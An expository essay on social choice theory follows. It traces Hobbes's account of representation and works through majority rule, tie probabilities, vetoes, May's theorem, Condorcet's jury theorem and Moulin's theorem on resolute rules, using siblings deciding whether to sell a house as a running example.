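# How one decision-maker can represent many people: voting rules, ties and vetoes

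## Hobbes's account of the representative, and the basic terms

A group whose members disagree can still act as one if it has a way to reach a single decision. Suppose three siblings, Ana, Ben and Carla, own a house together, and a buyer has made an offer and wants one reply, yes or no. Ana wants to sell, but Ben and Carla don't. They could vote, or they could let a solicitor decide for all of them. Either way, one answer will count as the answer of all three, including anyone who disagreed with it.

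Social choice theory, a field shared by economists, political scientists and philosophers, studies the rules by which groups combine votes or preferences. The underlying problem is older than the field. In *Leviathan* (1651), published as the English civil wars were ending, Thomas Hobbes tried to explain how a crowd of separate people could become a state with a will of its own. The general part of his answer, in Chapter 16, applies to trading companies and families as well as kingdoms.

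### Author, actor and authority

Hobbes starts from the word "person". The Latin *persona* meant the mask a stage actor wore, and it came to mean anyone who speaks in a role, in a law court as well as in a theatre. Someone who speaks for himself is a natural person. Someone who speaks for another is an artificial person, or actor, and the one who owns the actor's words and deeds is their author. Authority is the right to do an act, and an actor has it by commission from the person whose right it is. Hobbes models this relation on property, with the author owning what his actor does as an owner owns his goods.

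The scheme determines who is responsible for which acts. If Ana commissions a solicitor to sell her share of the house, the solicitor's signature binds Ana as her own would, but only within the terms of the commission. If Ana set a minimum price and the solicitor sold below it, Ana is not the author of that sale, and a buyer who did not know the solicitor's instructions bought at his own risk. A solicitor who pretends to have authority binds only herself.

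An actor can also speak for things that have no power to authorise anyone. Hobbes mentions a hospital and a bridge. An overseer may act for them, with authority from whoever owns or governs them. Guardians act for children in much the same way. The siblings' case is simpler because each of them can be an author.

### Why one representer makes one person

Three siblings are three authors, even if we call them "the family". According to Hobbes, they become one party through "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented". Ana, Ben and Carla must each consent to the same representative, but they can still disagree about the house. Because each gives authority separately, each owns whatever the representative does within its commission. Ana therefore owns a refusal even if she argued against it.

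Hobbes had been working towards this account for a decade. In *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), he held that nobody can ascribe an act to a crowd unless every member willed it. To act together, a crowd must therefore first agree unanimously that the will of the majority, of the majority of some named few, or of one man shall stand for the will of all. In *De Cive* (1642), he wrote that without an agreement to take the majority's will as everyone's, the multitude has no will at all. He added that if one man holds out, the others may form their commonwealth without him and keep the right of war against him. Neither book uses the vocabulary of authors and representatives, which Hobbes introduced in *Leviathan*.

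Everyone thus agrees once, at the founding, to the procedure. Later disagreement about particular questions does not undo that agreement. In *Leviathan* Hobbes stretches the founding consent rather far. He holds that a man who joins the meeting that chooses a sovereign has, by joining, tacitly promised to accept the result, even if he votes for the losing candidate.

Hobbes distinguishes authors who give their representative authority "without stint" from authors who limit what it may do. The second group own only the actions they commissioned. He applies this to chartered bodies in the second part of the book, *Of Common-Wealth*. When the assembly of such a body does something its charter does not allow, the members who did not vote for it are innocent, because the assembly could not represent anyone in that matter.

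Scholars disagree about what sort of thing the resulting "one person" is. Martell (2009), in *Hobbes on the Simulation of Collective Agency*, argues that for Hobbes some groups simulate agency but none is an agent in its own right. Flikschuh (2012), in *Elusive unity*, contrasts Kant, for whom the united will of the people is a standard for judging laws, with Hobbes, who requires an actual authority to do the uniting. The two readings are compatible, and on either one the siblings still need a person or procedure to produce the answer.

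### Four claims about a representative made of many

A representative can be one man or an assembly. The members of an assembly may disagree with each other, which is the problem the representative was meant to solve. Hobbes deals with this in three short paragraphs.

Hobbes first says that the voice of the greater number must count as the voice of all. He argues that each yes cancels a no until one side runs out, and the votes left over are the assembly's only voice. If Ana votes yes and Ben and Carla vote no, Ana's yes cancels one no, and nothing contradicts the other. This accurately describes a majority count, but it is less clear whether it gives a reason for counting that way.

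An even number of voters can tie. If a fourth sibling, Dev, acquires a share and the vote goes two against two, the voices cancel and none is left over to decide the matter. Hobbes says that a representative of even number is therefore often "mute and incapable of action", especially when it is small, because he thinks small bodies often split equally.

Yet equal votes can still settle some questions. If judges divide equally over an accused man, they have not condemned him, and not to condemn him is to absolve him. Hobbes insists that the reverse does not hold, so judges who fail to absolve a man have not thereby condemned him. He treats the choice between acting now and acting later the same way. If the votes are equal, nobody has ordered action now, and that amounts to an order for delay. In both examples, one of the two answers is what happens if the body does nothing, so a tie produces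 that answer.

Hobbes's last claim is that a body with an odd number of members, which cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if everyone votes, can still deadlock if each member has a "negative voice", a power to take away the effect of everyone else's votes. Such a body, he writes, "is no representative". He argues that people's opinions and interests differ so much that it will often be mute, sometimes in the matters of greatest consequence, and that it is especially unfit to govern in time of war. His reference to three or more "men or assemblies" suggests that he had England in mind. In Chapter 18 he blames the civil war on the opinion that King, Lords and Commons divided the sovereign powers between them.

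Hobbes's reason does not fully support his conclusion that a council of three with vetoes is not a representative. A council of four is also often mute, yet he calls it "unprofitable" without denying that it is a representative. *The Problem of the Unity of the Representative Assembly In Hobbes's Leviathan* reads the passage as advice that a government of this kind is unwise, though not impossible. That reading fits Hobbes's argument, which is about what happens "oftentimes", but it requires giving less weight to his flat denial. How much a veto silences a body depends on what its members want and what they can offer one another.

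### A negative vote and a veto

Within a single page, Hobbes uses "negative" in two senses that are easy to confuse. A negative vote, such as Ben's no, counts as one vote and cancels one yes. A negative voice, or veto, defeats a proposal however many votes support it. In a committee of five that decides by majority, a motion with four yeses and one no passes, unless the member who voted no has a veto.

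Politicians of the time knew the difference between a veto and one extra vote against a bill. On 18 February 1659 the House of Commons voted on whether to settle first what "Negative Voice", or veto, the chief magistrate, then the Lord Protector, should have in the passing of laws. *The Diary of Thomas Burton* records a member's objection that such a veto would reduce the House to the power of a single person, who could use it to preserve himself.

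### The working parts of a collective decision

Hobbes's account has most of the parts a modern analysis needs, but he names only a few. The table gives the modern terms, using the siblings' house as the example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | A person or body on whose behalf the representative decides | Ana, Ben and Carla are the principals |
| Representative | The assembly or single agent whose decision counts as the decision of all the principals | The siblings' meeting, or their solicitor |
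| Option | One of the things open to choice | Sell, or keep |
| Profile | The full list of the principals' votes, rankings or ratings on one occasion | Ana yes, Ben no, Carla no |
| Aggregation rule | A procedure that turns every profile into a decision | "Do whatever more of them vote for" |
| Default | What happens when the representative reaches no decision | The offer lapses on Friday and the siblings still own the house |
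| Anonymity | It makes no difference who cast which vote | One yes and two noes give the same result whether the yes is Ana's or Ben's |
| Neutrality | It makes no difference which option bears which name | If two votes are enough to sell, two votes are enough to keep |
| Resoluteness | The rule always names exactly one option | Majority rule always names one for three siblings who all vote yes or no, but not for four |

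A tie is a profile at which the rule leaves two or more options level. For example, under majority rule, yes and no are level when Ana and Dev vote yes and Ben and Carla vote no.

For a yes-or-no question the definitions fit into a little arithmetic. Number the principals from 1 to *n*, and write *v*ᵢ = +1 if principal *i* votes to sell and *v*ᵢ = −1 if he or she votes to keep. The profile is the list (*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ). Majority rule adds up the list:

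*S* = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ

and selects "sell" if *S* is above zero, "keep" if *S* is below zero, and neither if *S* is exactly zero. This is Hobbes's cancellation in symbols. The siblings' profile (+1, −1, −1) gives *S* = −1, which is his one uncontradicted no.

The properties are easy to check using the sum *S*. Shuffling the votes among the principals does not change *S*, so the rule is anonymous. If everyone changes sides, *S* changes sign and the decision flips, so the rule is neutral. *S* can be zero only when the number of votes is even, so the rule is resolute when the number is odd.

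A group may have good reasons to give up one of these properties. If Ana paid for most of the house, the siblings might let her vote count twice, which would give up anonymity. If a sale would be hard to reverse, they might require all three to agree to it. That rule is still anonymous, but it isn't neutral because it favours keeping the house. Hobbes's rule for a divided court isn't neutral either, since a tied vote always frees the accused. A casting vote, which lets one named person settle a tie, isn't anonymous.

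The default, meaning what happens if no decision is made, is separate from the voting rule. When four siblings split evenly, majority rule selects neither option, and in Hobbes's terms their representative is mute. The house still goes unsold, as Ben and Carla wanted, because of the terms of the buyer's offer, which none of the siblings chose. If they had earlier signed a contract to sell unless they voted to withdraw, the same two-two split would have sold the house.

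### Why a single agent needs a rule as much as an assembly does

Hobbes's theory seems to lead to a regress when the representative is an assembly. A multitude becomes one person only through a representer that is itself unified, but an assembly is also a multitude. If a second assembly represents the first, it needs a representer too. If one man represents the assembly, he is the real representative of the people and the assembly has nothing left to do. *The Problem of the Unity of the Representative Assembly In Hobbes's Leviathan* sets out this difficulty and proposes that a decision procedure can unify the assembly, provided that every member has authorised the procedure.

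A story in the paper shows why the proviso matters. Twelve friends go out to buy honey, having agreed to follow the majority. Seven prefer clover and five prefer mesquite, so the group buys clover. The beekeeper would rather sell them mesquite. If he is counted too, clover still wins, seven to six, but it would be odd to say that these thirteen people had decided anything, because the beekeeper never agreed with the others to abide by a vote. Any collection of people can contain a majority, but it binds only those who have accepted the procedure. On this reading, majority voting is Hobbes's default when the members have authorised no other procedure.

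The paper also requires that the same inputs always give the same result, counting any coin toss the rule calls for as an input. The members must know the procedure and the votes, so that each can tell what the assembly has decided, and they must commit to carrying out the decision. Some inputs can come from non-members. In a variant of the story, the friends split evenly, ask the beekeeper which honey he likes, and buy the other because he is known for his bad taste.

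A single agent that combines many people's wishes may still need rules for voting, ties and vetoes. Hobbes's monarch does not need them, because his subjects have submitted their judgments to his and he decides as he thinks fit, without combining their wishes. In Chapter 19 Hobbes counts among the advantages of monarchy that a monarch cannot disagree with himself, whereas an assembly can, to the point of civil war. He adds that a few absences can undo today what an assembly resolved yesterday.

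The siblings' solicitor is in a different position because she must do what her clients want, and they want different things. An instruction to act for all three does not settle what she should do when Ana disagrees with the other two. If she follows the majority, she applies the rule the siblings would have used in a vote. If she follows Ana because Ana pays the bill, she also applies an aggregation rule, though not an anonymous one. If she does whatever seems best to her, her own opinion decides every question on which they differ. Hobbes warned that whoever bears the person of the people also has private interests, and for the most part prefers them when they conflict with the public interest. He thought a monarch's interests were close enough to his subjects' to make this tolerable, but a solicitor's clients have less reason to believe that her interests are close to theirs.

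In a meeting, anyone who hears the votes and knows the rule can work out the result. The solicitor's clients can do so only if she tells them how she weighs their wishes. She can also face a tie. If Ana and Dev tell her to sell and Ben and Carla tell her not to, she can accept the offer or let the Friday deadline pass, and either choice gives one pair what they want.

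## Majority rule on a single yes-or-no question

Members of a meeting sometimes abstain, so the count of votes needs one more number. Keep +1 for a yes and −1 for a no, and write 0 for an abstention. The sum of the votes is then

*S* = *Y* − *N*

Here *Y* is the number of yeses and *N* the number of noes. As before, the sign of *S* gives the decision, and zero is a tie. Suppose Ana votes to sell, Ben abstains and Carla votes to keep. The profile is (+1, 0, −1), so *S* is 0 and the three-member body ties. Whether a tie is possible depends on the number of votes cast, so Hobbes's warning against bodies with an even number of members does not cover this case.

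Hobbes also assumed that one yes cancels one no, but votes can cancel at other rates. In a club that requires more than two yeses for every no, each no cancels two yeses. With three yeses and two noes, the ordinary count leaves one yes over, while the club's count, *Y* − 2*N*, is −1, so the noes are ahead. Both counts leave an uncontradicted voice, but they give opposite answers. To get from cancellation to majority rule, Hobbes needs a reason for the one-to-one rate.

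### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four requirements at once. Each member prefers yes, prefers no or is indifferent, and the rule turns every list of such votes into +1, −1 or 0. An indifferent member can represent one who abstains.

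Hansen (2009) sets out the four requirements in *Kenneth O. May* and, for each one, gives a rule that breaks only that requirement. The table adapts his examples to the siblings.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every profile has exactly one outcome | Majority rule, except that a tied vote adopts both options |
| Anonymity | Exchanging votes among the members leaves the outcome as it was | Majority rule with Ana's vote counting twice |
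| Neutrality | If every member reverses his or her vote, the outcome reverses too | A sale needs more than two yeses for each no |
| Positive responsiveness | If the outcome is yes or a tie, and one member moves towards yes while the others stay put, the outcome is yes | All must agree on yes or all on no, and anything else is a tie |

A member moves towards yes by going from no to abstention, from abstention to yes, or all the way from no to yes.

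The proof starts with any rule that meets all four conditions. Because the rule is anonymous, its outcome can depend only on the numbers of yeses, noes and abstentions, not on who cast them.

Now suppose the yeses and noes are equal in number but the outcome is yes. If everyone who voted changes sides, then by neutrality the outcome must change to no. But the numbers of yeses, noes and abstentions are the same as before, so by anonymity the outcome must still be yes. A decisive rule gives only one outcome for each profile, so the original outcome cannot have been yes. The same argument rules out no, so equal numbers must give a tie.

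Next, suppose yes leads by one vote. If one yes voter abstained instead, the numbers would be equal and the outcome would be a tie. Changing that abstention back to a yes moves one member towards yes from a tie, so by positive responsiveness the outcome is yes. The same argument then applies to a lead of two, a lead of three, and so on, so yes wins with any lead.

If the noes lead, reversing every vote makes yes lead and win, so by neutrality no wins in the original profile. The rule therefore agrees with majority rule on every profile. Conversely, majority rule meets all four conditions. It gives one outcome for every *S*, and it is anonymous and neutral, as shown in the previous section. A member who moves towards yes raises *S* by at least 1, which turns a tie into a yes.

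May calls a rule "decisive" if it gives an outcome for every profile, and he counts 0 as an outcome. Resoluteness is stricter, since a resolute rule must always name "sell" or "keep". When four siblings split evenly, majority rule is still decisive in May's sense, but it is not resolute. May reads the 0 as indifference on the part of the group, but Hobbes's word "mute" fits the siblings better because all four have firm views about the house.

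The theorem supplies the reason that Hobbes left out. One yes must cancel one no if the rule is to treat the members alike, treat the options alike and respond to every vote. Treating the members as equals is not enough by itself to require this. Saunders, in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, points out that a group could select one vote and let it settle the question, which he also considers democratic and egalitarian. If the siblings drew a ballot at random, each would have the same chance of deciding. May's theorem doesn't cover such a draw because the same votes can lead to different results.

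### Abstentions and the threshold

Simple majority rule compares the yeses with the noes and ignores everyone else. Many bodies require instead that the yeses make up more than half of some larger total. If that total is everyone present, including *A* members who abstain, a proposal passes when

*Y* > (*Y* + *N* + *A*) / 2, which is the same as *Y* > *N* + *A*.

An abstention now has the effect of a no, so it counts as −1 instead of 0 in the signed sum. At a meeting of 30 people where 10 abstain, 11 yeses are enough under simple majority rule, but this second rule requires 16. If the total is the whole membership, absent members also count as noes.

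This difference helped to bring down an Italian government. In February 2007 the government lost a vote in the Senate although 158 senators voted yes and only 136 voted no. Another 24 abstained, including two of the government's own supporters. Abstentions then had the effect of noes in the Senate, so the government needed 160 votes out of 318. The Senate changed its rule in 2017 and now compares only the yeses and noes. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote, an abstention works as a yes on subjects that require unanimity and as a no on those that require a qualified majority.

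A threshold that counts abstentions as noes favours the status quo, so it is not neutral. A body could restore neutrality by also requiring more than half of its members to vote no for a no to win, and treating every other result as a tie. But the rule would then no longer be positively responsive. If all five members of a committee abstain and one of them changes to yes, the outcome is still a tie.

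In *Majority Rule*, Novak (2014) nevertheless argues that members have equal influence only under absolute majority rule, which requires more than half of everyone entitled to vote. She uses an example from the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, in which 100 people may vote and the quorum, the smallest attendance at which the body can decide, is 51. If 51 attend, 26 of them can pass a proposal that the other 74 people oppose. This is a fair warning about poor turnout, especially if something has kept people away, but it isn't an objection to May's theorem, which allows for members who express no preference. Simple majority rule still treats every member alike. The quorum also makes leaving more effective than voting no, because if one of the 25 opponents walks out, only 50 people remain and the meeting cannot decide.

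### Why the result should bind the losers

Ana's yes cancels one no in the count, but she still wants to sell the house, and the count doesn't explain why she should accept the outcome. Waldron (1999), in *The physics of consent*, finds nothing "remotely satisfactory" in what Hobbes or Locke wrote to defend their use of majority decision, though he thinks their few lines may be the start of a satisfactory account.

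In Chapter 18, Hobbes answers that a man who joins the assembly tacitly promises to accept the majority's decision. If he protests afterwards, he breaks his own covenant and acts unjustly. This is plausible for Ana if she agreed to a vote and objected only after she lost. But attending a meeting shows at most that she would accept some procedure. She might have expected that a sale, or a refusal to sell, would need everyone's agreement.

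John Locke tried to close this gap by making majority rule part of what people consent to. In *Of the Beginning of Political Societies*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government*, he holds that people who agree to form a community become a single body politic, in which the majority may act for the rest. Novak objects to such arguments on the grounds that belonging to a community does not oblige members to approve everything its majority decides. She also doubts that a social contract can explain why real minorities comply, since people are not constantly aware of having made one.

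Hobbes also gives an argument that does not depend on consent. In the next sentence he says that a man must submit to the assembly's decrees, whether or not he joined it or was asked for his consent, or else remain in the condition of war, where anyone may destroy him without injustice. Someone who never joined has made no promise, so for him the argument is only a threat. The sociologist Georg Simmel later described majority voting similarly, as a substitute for a fight, with the count showing the minority that it is outnumbered. Novak answers that a smaller group can be physically stronger than a larger one.

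Hobbes cannot drop the promise, because a majority binds only those who have accepted the procedure, as in the story of the twelve friends and the beekeeper. *The Problem of the Unity of the Representative Assembly In Hobbes’s Leviathan* also describes a political danger in dropping it. Parliamentarian writers held that the people were already one body before they had a king, and could therefore restrict or take back the authority they had given him. If a majority could speak for the people without any prior agreement, the people would already be united, as those writers claimed. Hobbes therefore needs a prior agreement, and he treats attendance as a sign of it. That may be enough for three siblings in a kitchen, but it is hard to identify when people born under a government joined it.

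Another approach is to ask why people who have not yet voted would choose majority rule. *A Re-Interpretation of the Normative Foundations of Majority Rule* (2019) lists four standard defences for the case of two options. They rest on May's theorem, the number of people who live under a decision they voted for, the Rae-Taylor theorem, and Condorcet's jury theorem. Risse (2008), in *On the Philosophy of Group Decision Methods I*, finds "systematic deficiencies" in the standard arguments, and the last two theorems do depend on assumptions that can easily fail.

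### The chance of being on the winning side

Suppose the siblings must choose a voting rule before they know what questions will come up, and each wants to get their way as often as possible. Majority rule gives each of them the best chance, by the Rae-Taylor theorem (named after the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor). The usual version of the theorem assumes that every question has two options, that all members vote, and that each votes yes with the same probability, independently of the others. It also assumes that members care equally about every question and that an unwanted yes is as bad for them as an unwanted no.

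The signed sum *S* gives a short proof. Let *d* be +1 if the group decides yes and −1 if it decides no. The number of members who get their way, minus the number who don't, is *d* × *S*. Majority rule gives *d* the same sign as *S*, which makes this product as large as possible. If *S* is zero, either decision satisfies half the members. Majority rule therefore satisfies as many people as possible on every profile, and so also on average. Since the members have identical prospects, each one's chance of getting their way is the average number who do, divided by *n*, so majority rule maximizes that chance too.

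If three siblings are each as likely to vote yes as no, there are eight equally likely combinations of votes. In two of them, all three siblings agree, so they all win, meaning they get the result they voted for. In the other six, two of the three win under majority rule. That makes 18 wins out of a possible 24, so each sibling has a 0.75 chance of winning. If a yes needed all three votes, the chance would fall to 15 out of 24, or 0.625. If one ballot drawn at random decided the question, it would be two-thirds. Majority rule and the random draw both treat the siblings equally, but the higher chance of winning is a reason to prefer majority rule.

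The assumption of equal stakes matters a great deal. Suppose the sale is worth £50,000 to Ana, while Ben and Carla would each give up £5,000 to prevent it. *S* is still −1, so the family keeps the house. The theorem concerns how many people win, regardless of how much they win, so a group that wants to take account of strength of feeling needs more information than a yes or a no.

The theorem also offers little to a permanent minority. If Ben and Carla always agree and Ana always disagrees with them, majority rule still satisfies two people out of three every time, which is the most any rule can do, but Ana never wins. Her chances are no longer the same as the others', so she can't judge them from the average. She would do better with the random draw, which would give her one decision in three.

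Groups do not always divide so neatly. *Complexities of Majority Voting* notes that there must be a unique majority and a unique minority only when people vote on a single issue with two options. Over several issues there are likely to be several majorities with different members. If Ana loses on the house, Ben on the garden and Carla on the boat, each of them has been in the majority twice. The hope of winning next time is a common explanation of why minorities accept defeat. Novak regards it as incomplete, because minorities also comply after votes that nobody expects to repeat, such as referendums on joining the European Union. (She adds that some governments did hold a second referendum after voters had rejected membership or a treaty.)

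### Condorcet's jury theorem

So far the votes have expressed what people want, but votes can also express judgments about facts. Whether the roof will last another ten years has a correct answer, though whether the siblings should sell may not. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, used probability to work out how often a majority would be right about a question of fact.

His jury theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, that each voter finds it with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

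*P*ₙ = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. Unless *p* is 1, *P*ₙ rises and approaches 1 as the number of voters increases through the odd numbers.

If three siblings each independently judge the roof correctly with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, which is better than any sibling alone. With five such voters the probability is about 0.683, and with 101 it is about 0.98. If each voter is right with probability only 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability 0.352, which is worse than a single voter, and larger groups do worse still.

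This defence is narrower in scope than May's theorem. Novak calls it weak because it cannot cover moral decisions in which factual rightness is not the relevant test. Even on factual questions, giving everyone one vote can waste knowledge. If Ana is a surveyor who is right with probability 0.9, while Ben and Carla are each right with probability 0.6, a majority of the three is right with probability 0.792, so the family would do better to ask Ana.

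Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because people who vote together often rely on the same information. If all 101 voters adopt the conclusion of one surveyor's report that has a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority also has a 0.6 chance of being right. If voters all copy such a report on half of the questions and judge the rest independently, each with a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority's accuracy cannot rise above 0.8, however many people vote.

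Correlated errors can even make a majority less reliable than its members. Suppose the three siblings answer ten questions. All three are right on four of them. Only one sibling is right on each of the other six, and each sibling is right on two of those. Each sibling is then right six times out of ten, but the majority is right only four times.

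## How often votes tie, and why no fair rule settles every tie

Hobbes thought that a small body with an even number of members would often split equally, but he gave no figures. A simple model supplies some. Suppose that *n* members vote, that *n* is even, and that each member is as likely to vote yes as no, whatever the others do. All 2ⁿ profiles are then equally likely. A tie needs exactly *n*/2 yeses, and there are C(*n*, *n*/2) ways to choose the members who cast them, so the chance of a tie is

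*T*(*n*) = C(*n*, *n*/2) / 2ⁿ.

With four siblings, 6 of the 16 profiles tie. For larger bodies, Stirling's approximation, *n*! ≈ √(2π*n*) (*n*/e)ⁿ, gives a simpler formula. Using it for *n*! and for both copies of (*n*/2)! leaves

*T*(*n*) ≈ √(2 / (π*n*)).

| Members voting | Exact chance of a tie | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56.4% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| 8 | 27.3% | 28.2% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 8.0% |

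Hobbes was right that small bodies often tie, at least when opinion is evenly balanced. A council of four would tie on more than a third of its votes. But the chance of a tie falls only with the square root of the number of members, so a body must be four times as large to halve it. An assembly of 100 would still tie on about 8% of its votes.

### What makes ties rarer or more common

Even odds are a special case. If each member votes yes with probability *p*, and *k* stands for *n*/2, the chance of a tie becomes

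*T*(*n*) × (4*p*(1 − *p*))ᵏ.

The number in the outer brackets is 1 when *p* is one half and smaller otherwise. At *p* = 0.6 it is 0.96, which lowers the chance of a tie in a body of four only from 37.5% to 34.6%. In a body of 100, this factor applies fifty times, so the chance falls from 8.0% to about 1.0%. In a body of 1,000, the chance is less than one in ten billion.

Before a vote, people rarely know which way opinion leans. If every value of *p* is equally likely, every number of yeses from 0 to *n* is equally likely, and the chance of a tie is 1/(*n* + 1). That is 20% for a body of four and about 1% for a body of 100. Hobbes's remark about small numbers therefore holds without assuming even odds, though ties are less likely than with even odds.

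Voting in blocs can make ties more common. If an assembly of 100 consists of two parties of 50 and every member follows the party line, the vote ties whenever the parties disagree. If each party is as likely to favour a motion as to oppose it, independently of the other, half of all votes tie, as in a body of two. Looser discipline makes ties less common, but perhaps by less than one would expect. If the parties take opposite sides and each member independently breaks ranks with probability 0.1, the vote ties only when both parties have the same number of rebels. The chance of that is about 13%, still well above the 8.0% for 100 independent members.

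Absences, like abstentions, can leave an odd-sized body with an even number of votes. If each member of a committee of five is absent one time in ten, and those present are equally likely to vote yes or no, an even number will attend about a third of the time and about 13% of votes will tie. Under the same assumptions, a committee of four would tie on about 27% of votes, so the fifth member roughly halves the chance of a tie. In a large assembly, adding a member to make the number odd has almost no effect. With 100 or 101 members, each absent one time in ten, attendance is as likely to be even as odd, and the chance of a tie is about 4% in both cases.

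### Why the fourth vote adds nothing

When votes are judgments of fact, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, adding a voter who makes ties possible need not make the group less accurate. If three siblings are each right about the roof with probability 0.6, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability 0.648. Suppose Dev joins them, with the same independent 0.6 chance of being right, and the four toss a coin whenever they split evenly. All four are right with probability 0.1296, and exactly three are right with probability 0.3456. They tie with probability 0.3456, and the coin then gives the right answer half the time, which adds 0.1728. The total is 0.648, the same as for the three siblings without Dev.

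We can see why Dev makes no difference by counting his vote last. If the other three agree, or if they split two to one and he sides with the two, his vote doesn't change the result. It matters only when he sides with the one, because that makes a tie, which is decided by a coin toss.

The first three voters favor the right answer by one vote with probability 0.432, and Dev then votes for the wrong answer with probability 0.4, so this kind of tie has probability 0.1728. They favor the wrong answer by one vote with probability 0.288, and Dev then votes for the right answer with probability 0.6, so this kind of tie also has probability 0.1728. The coin reverses the first three voters' result in half of the ties of each kind, so adding Dev's vote is as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as the reverse.

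The same thing happens in any body of 2*k* equally reliable, independent voters. The chance that the last voter wrongly opposes a correct majority of one, and the chance that he rightly opposes a mistaken one, are both

C(2*k* − 1, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A group with an even number of voters that breaks ties by coin flip is therefore exactly as accurate as a group with one fewer voter. After three voters, accuracy rises again only with a fifth, because two new votes together can overturn a majority of one.

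Hobbes's picture of voices cancelling is accurate here as an account of evidence. A majority of one is as much evidence as a single vote, so one opposing vote of equal reliability cancels it, and a tie leaves the probabilities where they were before anyone voted. When a court divides equally, its vote therefore gives no evidence of guilt or innocence, provided that its judges are as good at recognising one as the other. Letting the accused go then rests on the court's initial presumption.

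All this assumes that the voters are equally reliable. If Dev were right with probability 0.9, adding him and still breaking ties with a coin flip would raise the group's accuracy from 0.648 to 0.756.

### Two people who want opposite things

A coin toss settles every tie, but a rule that uses one is not resolute, since the same votes can lead to different decisions. With two people and two options, no rule can be anonymous, neutral and resolute at once, however it counts the votes.

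The proof uses the same step as the part of May's theorem that dealt with equal votes. If Ana ranks sell above keep and Ben ranks keep above sell, neutrality requires the rule's choice to reverse when the names of the options are swapped. But swapping the names has the same effect as swapping the two ballots, so anonymity requires the choice to stay the same. May avoids this contradiction by allowing a tie as an outcome, but a resolute rule must always choose one option.

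Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, calls this the ANR impossibility, after anonymity, neutrality and "resolvability", another word for resoluteness. The proof doesn't assume majority rule, so it rules out every other method of counting too, and it works for any equal split between two options. So with two options, a fair and resolute rule exists exactly when the number of voters is odd, and majority rule is an example.

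### Moulin's theorem

With three or more options, an odd number of voters is no longer enough to prevent a tied result. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) examines four standard rules for choosing one winner when each voter ranks the options from best to worst without ties: Borda, Copeland, Minimax and Kemeny. All four are anonymous and neutral, but they guarantee a single winner only when there are two options and an odd number of voters.

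Other rules do better for some numbers of voters and options. In 1983, the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which numbers allow an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule. As Xia states the theorem, no such rule exists for *n* voters and *m* options exactly when *m* is a sum of divisors of *n*, each greater than 1. The sum may repeat a divisor or consist of just one. Six voters and five options don't allow such a rule, because 5 = 2 + 3 and both 2 and 3 divide 6. Two voters and three options do, because the only divisor available is 2, and no number of twos adds up to 3.

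With six voters and five options, no anonymous and neutral rule can always pick a single winner. Suppose the options a, b, c, d and e are renamed so that a and b swap, c becomes d, d becomes e, and e becomes c. Applying this renaming repeatedly to the ranking a, b, c, d, e gives six different rankings before returning to the first. If each voter submits a different one of these six, renaming the options on every ballot produces the same set of ballots and changes only who submitted which. An anonymous rule must then pick the same winner as before, while a neutral rule must pick the renamed winner, so the winner must be an option that the renaming leaves unchanged. There is no such option, because the renaming changes all five. The same construction works whenever the *m* options can be split into groups whose sizes are all divisors of the number of voters, *n*, greater than 1.

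For the converse, let *g* be the number of renamings of the options that leave a given profile with the same ballots in the same numbers, counting the renaming that changes nothing. Applying them to any one ballot gives *g* different rankings, since a renaming that moves any option changes every strict ranking. These *g* rankings must occur equally often in the profile. The ballots can therefore be split into groups of *g*, so *g* divides *n*.

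The renamings also sort the options into groups, where two options share a group if some renaming turns one into the other. By the orbit-stabiliser theorem, a standard result in group theory, the size of each group divides *g*, and so it also divides *n*. If every group had at least two members, *m* would be a sum of divisors of *n* above 1. When *m* is not such a sum, every profile has at least one option in a group of its own. The rule can choose that option without favouring anyone, as long as it makes the corresponding choice in all profiles that differ only by a change of names.

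### When the only fair choice is a bad one

A rule can pass all three tests and still be one that nobody would want. Suppose Ana and Ben have three offers for the house, a, b and c. Ana ranks them a, b, c and Ben ranks them b, a, c. Swapping the names of a and b turns each ballot into the other. An anonymous and neutral rule therefore cannot choose a, because it would then have to choose b on what amounts to the same pair of ballots. It cannot choose b for the same reason. That leaves only c, which both Ana and Ben rank last.

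Two people can rank three options in 36 ways. In six of these, they agree on the worst option but disagree about the other two, and every anonymous, neutral and resolute rule must choose the worst. In another six, their rankings are exact opposites, such as a, b, c and c, b, a, and the rule must choose b, a sensible compromise. In another six, they agree only on the best option, and the rule must choose it. In the remaining 18, the rule can choose any option.

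Social choice theorists call a rule efficient if it never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other option. Also requiring efficiency changes the condition under which a rule exists, and accounts of Moulin's work differ on that condition. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, credits Moulin with proving that an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists if and only if gcd(*n*, *m*!) = 1, meaning that *n* and *m*! share no divisor above 1. Ana and Ben's case, with two voters and three options, is a counterexample, because the greatest common divisor of 2 and 6 is 2 and yet a rule exists, although it is inefficient.

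Bubboloni and Gori (2017), in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, attribute a different form of the condition to Moulin, as the test for rules that are also efficient. They had earlier shown that the same condition applies to rules that produce a full ranking of the options instead of one winner. Both versions fit the counterexample, and the sum of divisors remains the right test for a single winner when efficiency is not required.

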